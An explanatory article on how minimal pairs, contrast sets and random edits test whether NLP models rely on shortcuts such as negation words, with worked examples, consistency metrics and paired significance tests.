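# Minimal pairs, contrast sets and random perturbation as tests for model shortcuts

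## Shortcuts, contrast sets and random perturbations

A shortcut is a decision rule that lets a machine-learning model score well on the usual test items without using the ability they are meant to measure. The input feature the rule relies on is its cue. Researchers can test for a shortcut by editing a test item and checking whether the model's answer changes. The edit may change one chosen feature, or it may be random, such as a typo, a missing word or shuffled words. Both kinds of test require only the model's answers, so they work on commercial systems that outsiders can query but not inspect.

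Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the usual definition of a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, as a rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Their simplest demonstration is a small network trained to sort pictures into stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with this layout but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to sort them by location. Location, shape and even the number of white pixels all gave the right answer in the training pictures. A test set from the same source as the training data has the same coincidences, so high accuracy on it does not show whether a model has learned a shortcut or the intended rule.

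*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a "spurious correlation" as a link in the data between an irrelevant feature and the correct answer. It uses "shortcut" only for cases where a model bases its decisions on that link. Dataset statistics can therefore show what a model might have learned, but one has to test the model to find out whether it did.

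### Negation words as a cue

The best-known example comes from natural language inference, where a model receives a premise and a hypothesis, each one sentence, and classifies the relation between them. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely not true, and "neutral" if it might be true or false. For the two large datasets for the task, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

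People who write thousands of such sentences fall into habits, and an easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) compared how often each word occurs with each answer and found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicate contradiction. They also trained a simple text classifier that never saw the premise, although the task is about the relation between the two sentences. It was right on 67% of SNLI and 52 to 54% of MultiNLI, where always giving the most common answer scores about 35%. Negation accounts for only part of this. Workers also tended to use vaguer words in entailed hypotheses ("animal" for "dog") and to add a purpose to neutral ones.

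*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 examples, of which only 1,521 are entailments with one of those four negation words. A model that relied on the negation cue could get all 1,521 wrong and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Models did pick up the cue. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) examined a sample of errors by the best model of its type at the time and attributed 13% of them to negation words. In one case, the premise was that enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* is dwindling, and the hypothesis was that the show is "no longer enthusiastically attended". The model labelled the pair a contradiction, although the correct label is entailment.

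### One item and four edits

The instructions for SNLI's crowd workers included the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". If the hypothesis is "The dogs are not moving", the correct answer is contradiction. Two hypothetical models both get this item right. The sound model compares the sentences and answers correctly. The negation-reliant model ignores the premise and answers "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains a negation word and "entailment" if it does not. The table shows four edits to the hypothesis, with the premise unchanged.

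| Version | Hypothesis | Sound model (correct answer) | Negation-reliant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The dogs are not moving. | contradiction | contradiction |
| Label-changing targeted edit | The dogs are not sitting. | entailment | contradiction |
| Label-preserving targeted edit | The dogs are motionless. | contradiction | entailment |
| Paraphrase | The dogs are not in motion. | contradiction | contradiction |
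| Random word deletion | The dogs not moving. | contradiction | contradiction |

A "label" is the correct answer for an input. In a targeted edit, the author deliberately changes one named feature of the input. Both edits here distinguish the two models. The "not sitting" edit keeps the negation word but changes what the hypothesis asserts, and with it the label, while "motionless" removes the negation word without changing the meaning.

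The paraphrase "not in motion" is a control because it rewords the sentence but keeps the negation cue. "Motionless" is a rewording too, so a model that changes its answer there might only be sensitive to wording. If the model's answer changes as often under paraphrases that keep the cue, the result for "motionless" is weak evidence that the model relies on negation. The change that these harmless rewordings cause is the paraphrase baseline.

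Random deletion removes "not" from the five-word hypothesis one time in five, leaving "The dogs are moving". The correct answer is then entailment, and both models predict it, one because it has compared the sentences and the other because the negation word is gone. Deleting "moving" leaves a fragment with no clear answer. The other three deletions damage the grammar or drop an article, and both models still predict contradiction. So on this item, no random deletion with a clear correct answer distinguishes the models.

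A more realistic model than the negation-reliant one might compare the sentences properly when no negation word is present and rely on the cue only when one is. It would pass an edit that uses "motionless" but fail one that uses "not sitting", so one kind of targeted edit can miss a shortcut that another would reveal.

An edit can also add the cue instead of removing it. Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis. The addition is true whatever the premise, so the correct answer stays the same, but the hypothesis now contains "not". In the same study, they tested a random perturbation by misspelling a randomly chosen word in the hypothesis, for example by swapping two neighbouring letters.

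### Where minimal pairs come from

A minal pair is two inputs that differ in one chosen respect and as little as possible otherwise, such as the original hypothesis and "The dogs are not sitting". The idea is much older than language models. Phonologists use minimal pairs to find which sound differences distinguish words in a language. For example, "bit" and "bet" differ in one vowel and mean different things, so English treats the two vowels as separate units.

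Dresher (2016), in *Contrast in Phonology, 1867–1967*, traces this reasoning to Henry Sweet's *Handbook of Phonetics* of 1877. Sweet compared "bait" and "bet", whose vowels differ in three ways: the vowel of "bait" is longer and tenser, and it ends in a glide. Because these differences occur together, the two words alone do not show which one matters. Sweet settled on the glide, observing among other things that a speaker can make a targeted edit, lengthening a short vowel, without turning it into the corresponding long one. In a "near minimal pair", the words differ in a second way, and according to christianlehmann.eu's *Minimal pair in general*, that second difference is equally responsible for the change in meaning. Similarly, if an edit to a test sentence changes both its negation and its length, either could explain a changed answer.

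*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmarking study, credits Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg with bringing minimal pairs to language models. Their 2016 paper, *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested whether neural networks predict "are" or "is" after a phrase such as "the keys to the cabinet". A rule like "agree with the most recent noun" works for many ordinary sentences but picks the wrong verb here. On ordinary sentences, a network given only the nouns still got the verb right about 95% of the time, which showed how little knowledge of syntax those sentences require.

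*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 67 grammatical contrasts in English with 1,000 pairs each, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) is a Romanian version covering 50 phenomena. In these grammar tests, the model passes if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so each pair gives one result. In natural language inference, the model answers each member of the pair separately, so it can get one right and the other wrong.

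### Words that papers use differently

A contrast set is a test item together with small edits of it that usually change the correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues introduced the term in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) and built such sets for ten datasets. Their formal definition is looser than the usual practice. It allows any sample of inputs close to the original item, with correct answers that typically, but not always, differ from the original answer. They leave experts to judge what counts as close. They want the edits to be small so that the original's cues remain while the correct answer changes, as "not" remains in "The dogs are not sitting". Their stricter measure, contrast consistency, requires the model to answer every item in the set correctly.

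Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples as almost the opposite of contrast sets. An adversarial example is an input edited so that the model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same, and finding one usually requires access to the model. Experts write contrast sets without consulting a model, so that the items are not biased towards one system's weaknesses.

Some work uses "contrast set" for edits that are meant to preserve the correct answer. Sanwal (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets*, replaced verbs, adjectives and adverbs in SNLI hypotheses with synonyms, and the accuracy of the small model under test fell from 89.9% to 72.5%. Some of the synonyms are doubtful (a man who "talks on a cellphone" becomes one who "babbles"), but if the drop is meaningful, it shows that the model changes its answer too readily. Sanwal concludes the reverse,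 that models are too stable when an edit alters the meaning. Supporting that conclusion would require a contrast set in the original sense, where the edits change the correct answer. Readers need to check whether the correct answers change before interpreting scores on a contrast set.

"Random" and "label-preserving" are also easy to confuse. A random perturbation is an edit whose place or content was not chosen to test a particular feature, and it may or may not change the correct answer. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) catalogues 68 text edits, most of them meant to preserve meaning, and uses a language model to judge whether they do. The model judged that layout changes preserved meaning every time, and that word-level edits, which include typos, dropped words and synonyms, did so in 74% of cases.

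"Probe" here means a test input. Much of the literature uses "probing" to mean training a separate classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's internal representations, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*. That method can show that a model encodes whether a sentence is negated, while editing the input directly tests whether the model's answers depend on the negation.

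### Flip rate and accuracy drop

The flip rate is the share of items on which the model's answer changes after an edit, whether or not either answer is correct. The accuracy drop is the model's accuracy on the original items minus its accuracy on the edited ones. When edits preserve the label, a flip from right to wrong increases the drop, a flip from wrong to right reduces it, and a flip between two wrong answers leaves it unchanged.

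For this reason, models with the same flip rate can lose different amounts of accuracy. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) prepends false health claims to 300 test items. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, or some 58 items, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 percentage points of accuracy (a net loss of 18 correct answers) and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8 (a net loss of 24). Tran reports an even wider gap between flip rate and accuracy loss. Swapping in easily confused words changed around fifty answers on each model but left accuracy almost unchanged on all of them.

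Papers also count flips differently. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which alters names and number formats in school mathematics problems, counts a flip only when a right answer becomes wrong. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which deals with distorted images, reports harmful and helpful flips separately. Flip rates from two papers are comparable only if both count the same kinds of flips over the same kind of items.

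A low flip rate is not always a good sign either. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) distinguishes strong edits, which should change a model's answer, from negligible ones such as paraphrases, which should not. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested strong edits by adding a negation to questions that models had answered correctly. For example, a model fails to flip if it still answers "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer on 52% of the negated questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on about 40%. In these cases negation has too little effect on the answer, which is the reverse of the fault in natural language inference.

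In the example of the dogs in the field, a single flip rate covering both kinds of edit doesn't distinguish the sound model from the negation-reliant one. Each model flips on one of the two targeted edits, the sound model on "not sitting" and the negation-reliant model on "motionless", so both have a flip rate of 50%. Yet the sound model answers both edited items correctly, while the negation-reliant model gets both wrong.

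## What theory says each kind of edit can reveal

A model can fail an edited item in two opposite ways. It shows excess sensitivity if it changes its answer when the correct answer hasn't changed, and excess invariance if it keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction for image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Most earlier work on adversarial examples dealt with excess sensitivity. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated excess invariance by constructing images with quite different contents for which a classifier gave exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 of its categories.

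Both faults occur in natural language inference. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives an example from MultiNLI. The premise is that employers are still driving, and the hypothesis is that they "have continued to operate motor vehicles". The model correctly answered "entailment". Swapping in near-synonyms, such as "incessant" for "continued", changed its answer to "neutral", although the edit was supposed to preserve the meaning. When another edit changed the employers in the hypothesis to employees, the model still answered "entailment" with 99.5% confidence.

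### Which edits expose a shortcut

A model that relies on a shortcut is too sensitive to the cue and too invariant to everything else. Whether an edit exposes the shortcut depends on whether it changes the cue, the label, both or neither. The table shows these four combinations for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "The dogs are not moving".

| | Negation kept | Negation removed |
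|---|---|---|
| Label kept (contradiction) | "not in motion": negation-reliant model is right | "motionless": negation-reliant model is wrong |
| Label changed (to entailment) | "not sitting": negation-reliant model is wrong | "moving": negation-reliant model is right |

The shortcut shows only when the cue and the label come apart, so even a label-changing edit such as "moving" can miss it.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, divides such evaluations into invariance tests, which change something that should not matter, and sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that flips the correct answer. Sensitivity tests can expose a model whose answer depends only on the cue. If two items share the cue but have different correct answers, the model gives both the same answer and gets at least one wrong.

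Invariance tests offer no such guarantee. When an edit preserves the label, a model that was right can pass by keeping its answer, whatever cue it relies on. A model that always answers "contradiction" ignores every decisive word, yet it passes every label-preserving test on the items it originally got right. The negation-reliant model ignores the verb, so replacing "moving" with a synonym cannot change its answer. It fails a label-preserving test only if the edit adds or removes a negation, and testers who do not suspect that cue may never try such an edit.

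Some benchmarks guard against this. *FormInv* (2026) rephrases mathematical statements, most of which are true theorems, so a model biased towards "true" could seem consistent. It therefore includes false statements as controls. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores the two faults separately for models that rate how well a caption fits an image. One score is the average change in the rating when the caption is paraphrased. Another is how often a caption with a wrong object, colour or number is rated below the original, where chance is 50%.

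### The local decision boundary

Gardner and colleagues use a geometric picture to argue for contrast sets. They imagine test items as points on a plane, with a winding line, the true decision boundary, separating one label from the other. If people collect the data in a biased way, whole regions of the plane stay empty, and a much simpler line can separate the remaining points. Training and test items come from the same biased collection, so a model that has learned the simpler line does well on the test.

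SNLI has few entailments that contain a negation word, and the simple rule "negation means contradiction" fails mostly on those examples. Because a dataset can't fill every such gap, Gardner and colleagues add examples close to individual test items. For an item x, they define the local decision boundary as the set of all inputs x′ within a distance ε of x, each with its correct label. A contrast set is a sample from this set. For "The dogs are not moving", it might include "The dogs are not sitting" and "The dogs are not asleep", both entailments that the rule would label as contradictions.

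Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set gives only an upper bound on how well a model matches the true boundary. Suppose a model gets every version right for 70 of 100 contrast sets. For some of those 70 items, it may still fail on a nearby sentence that nobody wrote, so the share of items around which it is right everywhere is at most 70% and could be far lower. A failure shows that the model's boundary is wrong near that item, but a model can also pass when its boundary there is wrong. For example, the negation-reliant model passes a contrast set made up of "not moving" and "moving".

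They recommend tightening the bound by editing items from the ordinary test set and by keeping contrast sets out of the training data, because a model trained on them could learn new shortcuts.

### Small edits and random edits

The definition requires a distance between inputs, but no simple distance matches changes in meaning. Substituting one word turns "The dogs are not moving" into "The dogs are not sitting" and changes the label, while turning it into "The dogs are motionless" takes a substitution and a deletion but keeps the label. A model trained to keep its answer under any change of up to two words would have to mislabel "The dogs are not sitting" as a contradiction.

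Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that finding a distance that always puts same-label inputs closer together than different-label ones is at least as hard as solving the task, because such a distance would let one classify any input by its nearest labelled neighbour. They also tested a handwritten-digit classifier whose training relied on a poor distance. For 87% of test images, it was mathematically guaranteed that no change below a set size would alter the classifier's correct answer. Within that limit, they edited images by hand until people saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 12% of these edited images, which is about chance.

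Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in text. They trained models on MultiNLI with random synonym swaps, then searched for word swaps that caused errors. For the language model BERT, this training reduced the share of items on which synonym attacks succeeded from 36% to 11%, but raised the share for antonym attacks from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, a related model, the share for antonym attacks rose from 56% to 67%. Training on synonyms and antonyms together reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary training. A model that improves on label-preserving tests may have become worse at detecting changes that alter the correct label.

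A further weakness of random perturbations is that they typically have to be much larger than the best-aimed change to alter a model's answer. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much larger for inputs made of numbers, such as images. The ratio is about √d, where d is the number of values in the input, so with 10,000 values random noise has to be about 100 times as large. The reason is easiest to see when the boundary between two answers is flat. Only the part of a step that points straight at the boundary brings the input closer to it, and in a random direction that part is about 1/√d of the step.

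The result holds if the boundary does not curve too sharply near the item. It doesn't apply directly to text, where an edit replaces whole words, but it explains how a small targeted edit can change a model's answer even when a lot of random noise does not. Random edits also come without labels, so someone has to read each damaged sentence to decide the correct answer.

### Competency problems

Contrast sets target gaps around single items. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) consider whole datasets and take the radical position that, for language understanding, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label counts as a gap. They define a competency problem as one in which every label is equally likely given any one feature. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negative or sarcastic film review, even if it is more common in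 positive ones, and so judges the whole sentence. By the same reasoning, the word "not" alone should not help predict whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise.

Real datasets depart from this ideal because the people who write the examples have habits. In the paper's model, a writer thinks of an unbiased example, but if a certain word appears with the "wrong" one of two labels, the writer discards the example with probability r and thinks of another. Among examples containing that word, the share with the favoured label is then 1/(2 − r), which is 50% when r = 0 and 67% when r = 0.5. Collecting more data from the same writers does not bring the share back to 50%.

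This leads to a statistical test for each word:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is one third in SNLI. If a word occurs 100 times, 40 of them in contradictions, z is 1.4, which could easily happen by chance. If it occurs 10,000 times and 40% are in contradictions, z is 14. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues corrected for testing 28,000 words, which puts the threshold at about 5. The test flagged many more words than earlier methods, including "for" and "to" as signs of "neutral" and "there" and "near" as signs of entailment.

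These are facts about the dataset, so they also tested whether a model had learned them. They fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly linked to it with the 50 least linked. The model assigned the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly linked words. But one-word inputs are unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

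Small edits can remove such correlations if they flip the label about half the time. Suppose that 80% of hypotheses with "not" are contradictions and 20% are entailments. If editors keep "not" and always flip the label, 20% of the edited hypotheses are contradictions, so the correlation is as strong as before but reversed. If they flip the label half the time, 50% are contradictions and the correlation is gone. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues prove a general version of this result and recommend that editors who want unbiased data flip the label about half the time for each feature. Their proof assumes that the choice of feature to edit is independent of whether the label flips. They concede that human editors cannot realistically meet this condition.

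They checked the rule on two of the 2020 contrast sets. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, 43% of edits flipped the label for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions still predicted the answer. In the IMDb film reviews, every edit flipped the label, and the edited reviews had about as many predictive words as the originals. A model trained on such reviews would learn new shortcuts. The reviews still work as a test if they are scored together with the originals. In the "not" example, the model that relies on negation would get 80% of the originals and 20% of the edits right, an average of 50%.

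Shortcuts can remain after single-word correlations are removed. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a four-item training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, yet a model can memorise the word pairs and then label "not very good" as positive. Balancing all combinations of words would leave the model nothing to learn from.

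Theory also gives a reason to expect excess invariance in particular. When the space of possible inputs is large, a dataset rarely contains two items that differ in just one feature. It therefore provides little evidence of how often one small change should flip the label, and a learner biased toward simple rules may learn one whose output seldom flips. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have such a bias. On long inputs, they can fit a function whose output often flips under one-symbol changes only if their parameters are so finely balanced that small disturbances to them ruin the fit. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that untrained transformers have a related bias and observes that it persists after training.

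The 2024 paper says that its proof does not by itself predict how models behave on real data. Current models also show excess sensitivity. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant context influenced every model tested on inferring a person's gender.

### Informativeness and invariance

The competency assumption treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike if both predict a positive review. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that this merges two properties. A word is informative if its presence helps to predict the label. The label is invariant to a word if changing that word doesn't change the label. Whether a word is informative doesn't determine whether the label is invariant to it, or vice versa.

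Eisenstein's demonstration uses a toy grammar of reviews such as "the pizza is delicious" and "the sushi isn't great". If the reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment. So a word can be informative even when the label is invariant to it. Conversely, if half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, "isn't" predicts nothing. Neither does "great", because it appears as often in "isn't great" as in "is great", yet changing either word reverses the sentiment.

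The statistical test for competency problems detects informativeness, so it would flag "pizza" in the first case and miss "isn't" in the second. Eisenstein argues that a correlation is worth removing when the word is informative but the label is invariant to it, and that only knowledge of the task can identify such cases. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, with about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender mentioned. Before they could train a model to respond equally well to both prompts, they had to label each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer.

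Unlike "pizza", "not" in the running example is informative and also affects the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such words as necessary but not sufficient. Deleting "not" from "The dogs are not moving" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary there. Adding it to the neutral sentence "The dogs are chasing a ball" leaves the label neutral, so it isn't sufficient.

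For a word of this kind, a changed answer after deletion is no evidence of a shortcut, because a sound model changes its answer too. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the test must keep the word and change its surroundings, as "not sitting" does. But the new surroundings bring in new features, and a model might fail on "not sitting" because it has not learned that running implies not sitting. They illustrate the problem with another shortcut, which predicts entailment when the two sentences share most of their words. On items where this rule gives the wrong answer, RoBERTa scored 56% in a specially written test set with unusual grammar but 94% in MultiNLI itself.

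### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, formally define what it means to pass an invariance test. Let Z be something that should not affect the answer, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. A label-preserving minimal pair is an attempt to write down X(z) and X(z′) for one item.

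The meaning of "everything else the same" depends on how the data came about. In some datasets the text causes the label. For example, readers of a product review decide from its text whether to mark it as helpful. In others the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes a review to explain a star rating they already have in mind. Veitch and colleagues put MultiNLI in the second group, because crowd workers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. They take Z to be whether the worker intended to use a negation.

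In the dogs example, if the label came first, the edit should produce what a worker asked for a contradiction would have written without a negation. "The dogs are motionless" is a good answer, and the label stays the same because the worker was given it before writing. If the text came first and an annotator labelled it afterwards, removing the negation could just as well give "The dogs are moving", with a different label. In Eisenstein's toy model, the text causes the label, so the label is not invariant to negation.

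The causal direction also determines how to test for invariance when no edited pairs are available. If the label causes the text, an invariant model's answers must be independent of Z among items with the same correct label. If the text causes the label, and some outside factor has linked Z to the label, the answers must be independent of Z across all items together. Suppose a test has 1,000 hypotheses with a negation and 1,000 without. Contradictions make up 800 of the first group and 400 of the second, and the rest are entailments. The table gives the share that each model labels "contradiction".

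| Items compared | Sound model, with / without negation | Negation-reliant model, with / without negation |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 80% / 40% | 100% / 0% |
| Contradictions only | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| Entailments only | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Comparing all items would wrongly suggest that the sound model uses a shortcut, because it answers "contradiction" more often for negated hypotheses. It does so only because more of them are contradictions. Comparing items with the same label separates the two models correctly.

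Veitch and colleagues tested this by training models with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. On MultiNLI, the penalty for differences within each label greatly improved accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of label and negation, while the penalty for differences across all items did not. In an experiment with product reviews where the label caused the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to edits than a model trained without a penalty.

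Meeting the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that such conditions put no limit on how often a model's answer would change under the edit. For example, a model might recognise half of all contradictions only when they contain a negation and the other half only when they do not. If negations are spread evenly over both halves, the model labels 50% of the negated contradictions correctly and 50% of the others, so comparing the two groups shows no difference. Yet rewriting any of these contradictions to add or remove the negation would change the model's answer, so the flip rate is 100%.

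## Scoring pairs and calculating how many examples are needed

Edited pairs can reveal shortcuts that comparisons between groups of unedited items miss, but only if the score treats each pair as a unit. Accuracy counts each item separately. Suppose a test has 100 pairs like "The dogs are not moving" (a contradiction) and "The dogs are not sitting" (an entailment). The negation-reliant model answers "contradiction" every time, so it gets one item right in each pair and scores 50%. A model that gets both items right in half the pairs and both wrong in the other half also scores 50%.

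Contrast consistency separates these two models:

contrast consistency = |{B ∈ 𝓑 : ŷ(x) = y(x) for every x in B}| / |𝓑|

Here 𝓑 is the collection of contrast sets, B is one of them, ŷ(x) is the model's answer to item x, and y(x) is the correct answer. The numerator counts the sets in which the model makes no mistake. The model that relies on negation scores 0%, and the other model scores 50%. Some papers instead use "consistency" to mean how often a model gives the same answer to several paraphrases, whether or not that answer is right.

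Accuracy limits how high or low consistency can be. With *n* pairs and *a* correct answers out of 2*n*, at most *a*/2 pairs (rounded down) can be consistent, because each needs two correct answers. At least *a* − *n* pairs (or zero, if that is negative) must be consistent, because each of the 2*n* − *a* wrong answers can spoil at most one pair. A model with 80% accuracy therefore has a consistency between 60% and 80%. In sets of four items, the same accuracy allows anything from 20% to 80%. Larger sets are also harder to pass by luck. Tossing a coin between two labels gets 25% of pairs completely right but only 6% of sets of four, so consistency scores are comparable only between sets of the same size.

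### Relative consistency

A more accurate model will usually be more consistent too, simply because it makes fewer mistakes. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose a measure that allows for this. They take the model's number of correct answers as given and count the ways of distributing them over the items. The number of arrangements with exactly c consistent pairs is

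m(c, a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first factor chooses the c consistent pairs, which use up 2c correct answers. The other a − 2c correct answers must all go to different pairs, or they would create another consistent pair, and the second factor chooses those pairs. The last factor covers which member of each such pair is the correct one. Relative consistency is the share of all C(2n, a) arrangements that have c consistent pairs or fewer:

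RC(c, a) = [m(0, a) + m(1, a) + … + m(c, a)] / C(2n, a)

With 5 pairs and 8 correct answers, there are C(10, 8) = 45 arrangements. The two wrong answers fall in the same pair in 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 of them, which leaves four consistent pairs. In the other 10 × 1 × 4 = 40, they fall in different pairs, which leaves three. A model with four consistent pairs has a relative consistency of 100%, and one with three has 40/45, or 89%. Three is the fewest possible at this accuracy, so a high relative consistency means little with so few pairs.

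A better model can have a lower relative consistency. Johnson and Marasović compare two hypothetical models on 100 pairs. One gets 130 of the 200 items right and has 45 consistent pairs, while the other gets 150 right and has 55. The second model is the better one to use, but its relative consistency is 37.1%, compared with 93.0% for the first. If 130 correct answers were spread at random across the items, about 42 pairs would be consistent on average, so 45 is better than chance. With 150 correct answers, the average would be about 56, so 55 is slightly worse than chance. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing training methods than for choosing between finished models.

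Relative consistency is also useful for finding shortcuts. It falls when a model relies on a cue, because the model tends to get only one item right in pairs where both items contain the cue but have different correct answers. Johnson and Marasović rescored a question-answering model, UnifiedQA-v2, on CondaQA, a dataset of reading questions about negation. CondaQA edits each passage in three ways, by rewording the negation, changing what it applies to, or removing it. The model's "large" version, with standard training, had an accuracy of 66 to 67% on all three kinds of pair. Its relative consistency was 100% for rewording, but only 17% for changes in what the negation applies to and 10% for removal. Excess invariance would produce this pattern, because repeating a correct answer causes an error only when the correct answer changes. For a bigger version of the model, the two low figures rose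 to 81% and 89%.

The counting formula assumes that all items are equally hard, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is untrue of real datasets. Suppose a model always gets 50 easy pairs right and guesses on 50 hard ones, with a 50% chance of getting each item right. Its accuracy averages 75%, and about 62 of the 100 pairs are consistent, compared with 56 if the same number of correct answers were spread at random. Its relative consistency is therefore above 99%, even though it is only guessing on the hard pairs. Relative consistency can also be misleadingly low if the edited items are harder than the originals for a reason unrelated to shortcuts, such as awkward wording. If accuracy is 95% on the originals and 55% on the edits, and the results are otherwise independent, about 52 pairs are consistent, again compared with 56. A low relative consistency is therefore a reason to inspect the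 pairs, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut.

### Comparing results on the same items

A shortcut test usually compares two rates, such as the flip rate after a targeted edit and the flip rate after a paraphrase. If the same items receive both edits, most of them may tell us nothing about the difference. An item whose answer flips under both edits, or under neither, adds equally to both rates. McNemar's test uses only the items with different outcomes:

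z = (n₁₂ − n₂₁) / √(n₁₂ + n₂₁)

Here n₁₂ is the number of items that flip only under the targeted edit, and n₂₁ is the number that flip only under the paraphrase. If the two edits have the same effect, each of these items is equally likely to be counted in n₁₂ or n₂₁, and z falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) includes an example with 161 cancer patients. Before a follow-up treatment, 65 of them had a complete response, and afterwards 75 did. Nothing changed for 139 patients. Of the other 22, 16 gained a complete response and 6 lost it, so z = 10/√22 = 2.13 and the p-value is 0.033. Treating the before and after counts as if they came from separate groups of 161 patients gives a p-value of about 0.26, so the difference is fairly convincing only when the pairing is used. The paired z depends only on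 the patients whose response changed, so adding a thousand unchanged patients would not affect it.

When few pairs differ, the version of the test matters. The "exact" version calculates the p-value from coin-toss probabilities. Fagerland and colleagues found it far too cautious, with a false-alarm rate barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, when the intended rate is 5%. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. In the cancer example, this lowers the p-value from 0.053 to 0.035. The mid-p test's false-alarm rate stayed within 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they tried. The simple z formula exceeded that limit in 29% of the scenarios, but its rate never went above 5.4%.

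The same reasoning applies to scores that are not just right or wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of a difference between two scores on the same questions:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the same questions are hard in both conditions, as they usually are. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, and so halves the number of questions required. (Miller's own worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

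Part of the remaining noise comes from the model itself, which may answer the same question differently on two runs. To measure this, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency-room triage, ran 500 unedited patient descriptions through Gemini 3 Flash twice and checked how often the answer changed. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much it can help on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. Two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison of single answers. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

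Miller advises against removing the noise by setting the model to always give its most likely answer, even though this takes less compute. With that setting, a model that would answer a question correctly 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would answer it correctly 40% of the time never does. This moves the uncertainty from the answers into the differences between questions, which averaging repeated answers to the same question cannot reduce.

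### Several edits of one item

Counting ten paraphrases of each item as separate examples overstates the size of a small test, because the answers to paraphrases of the same item are not independent. A model may flip on most paraphrases of an item when its confidence is low and on none when its confidence is high.

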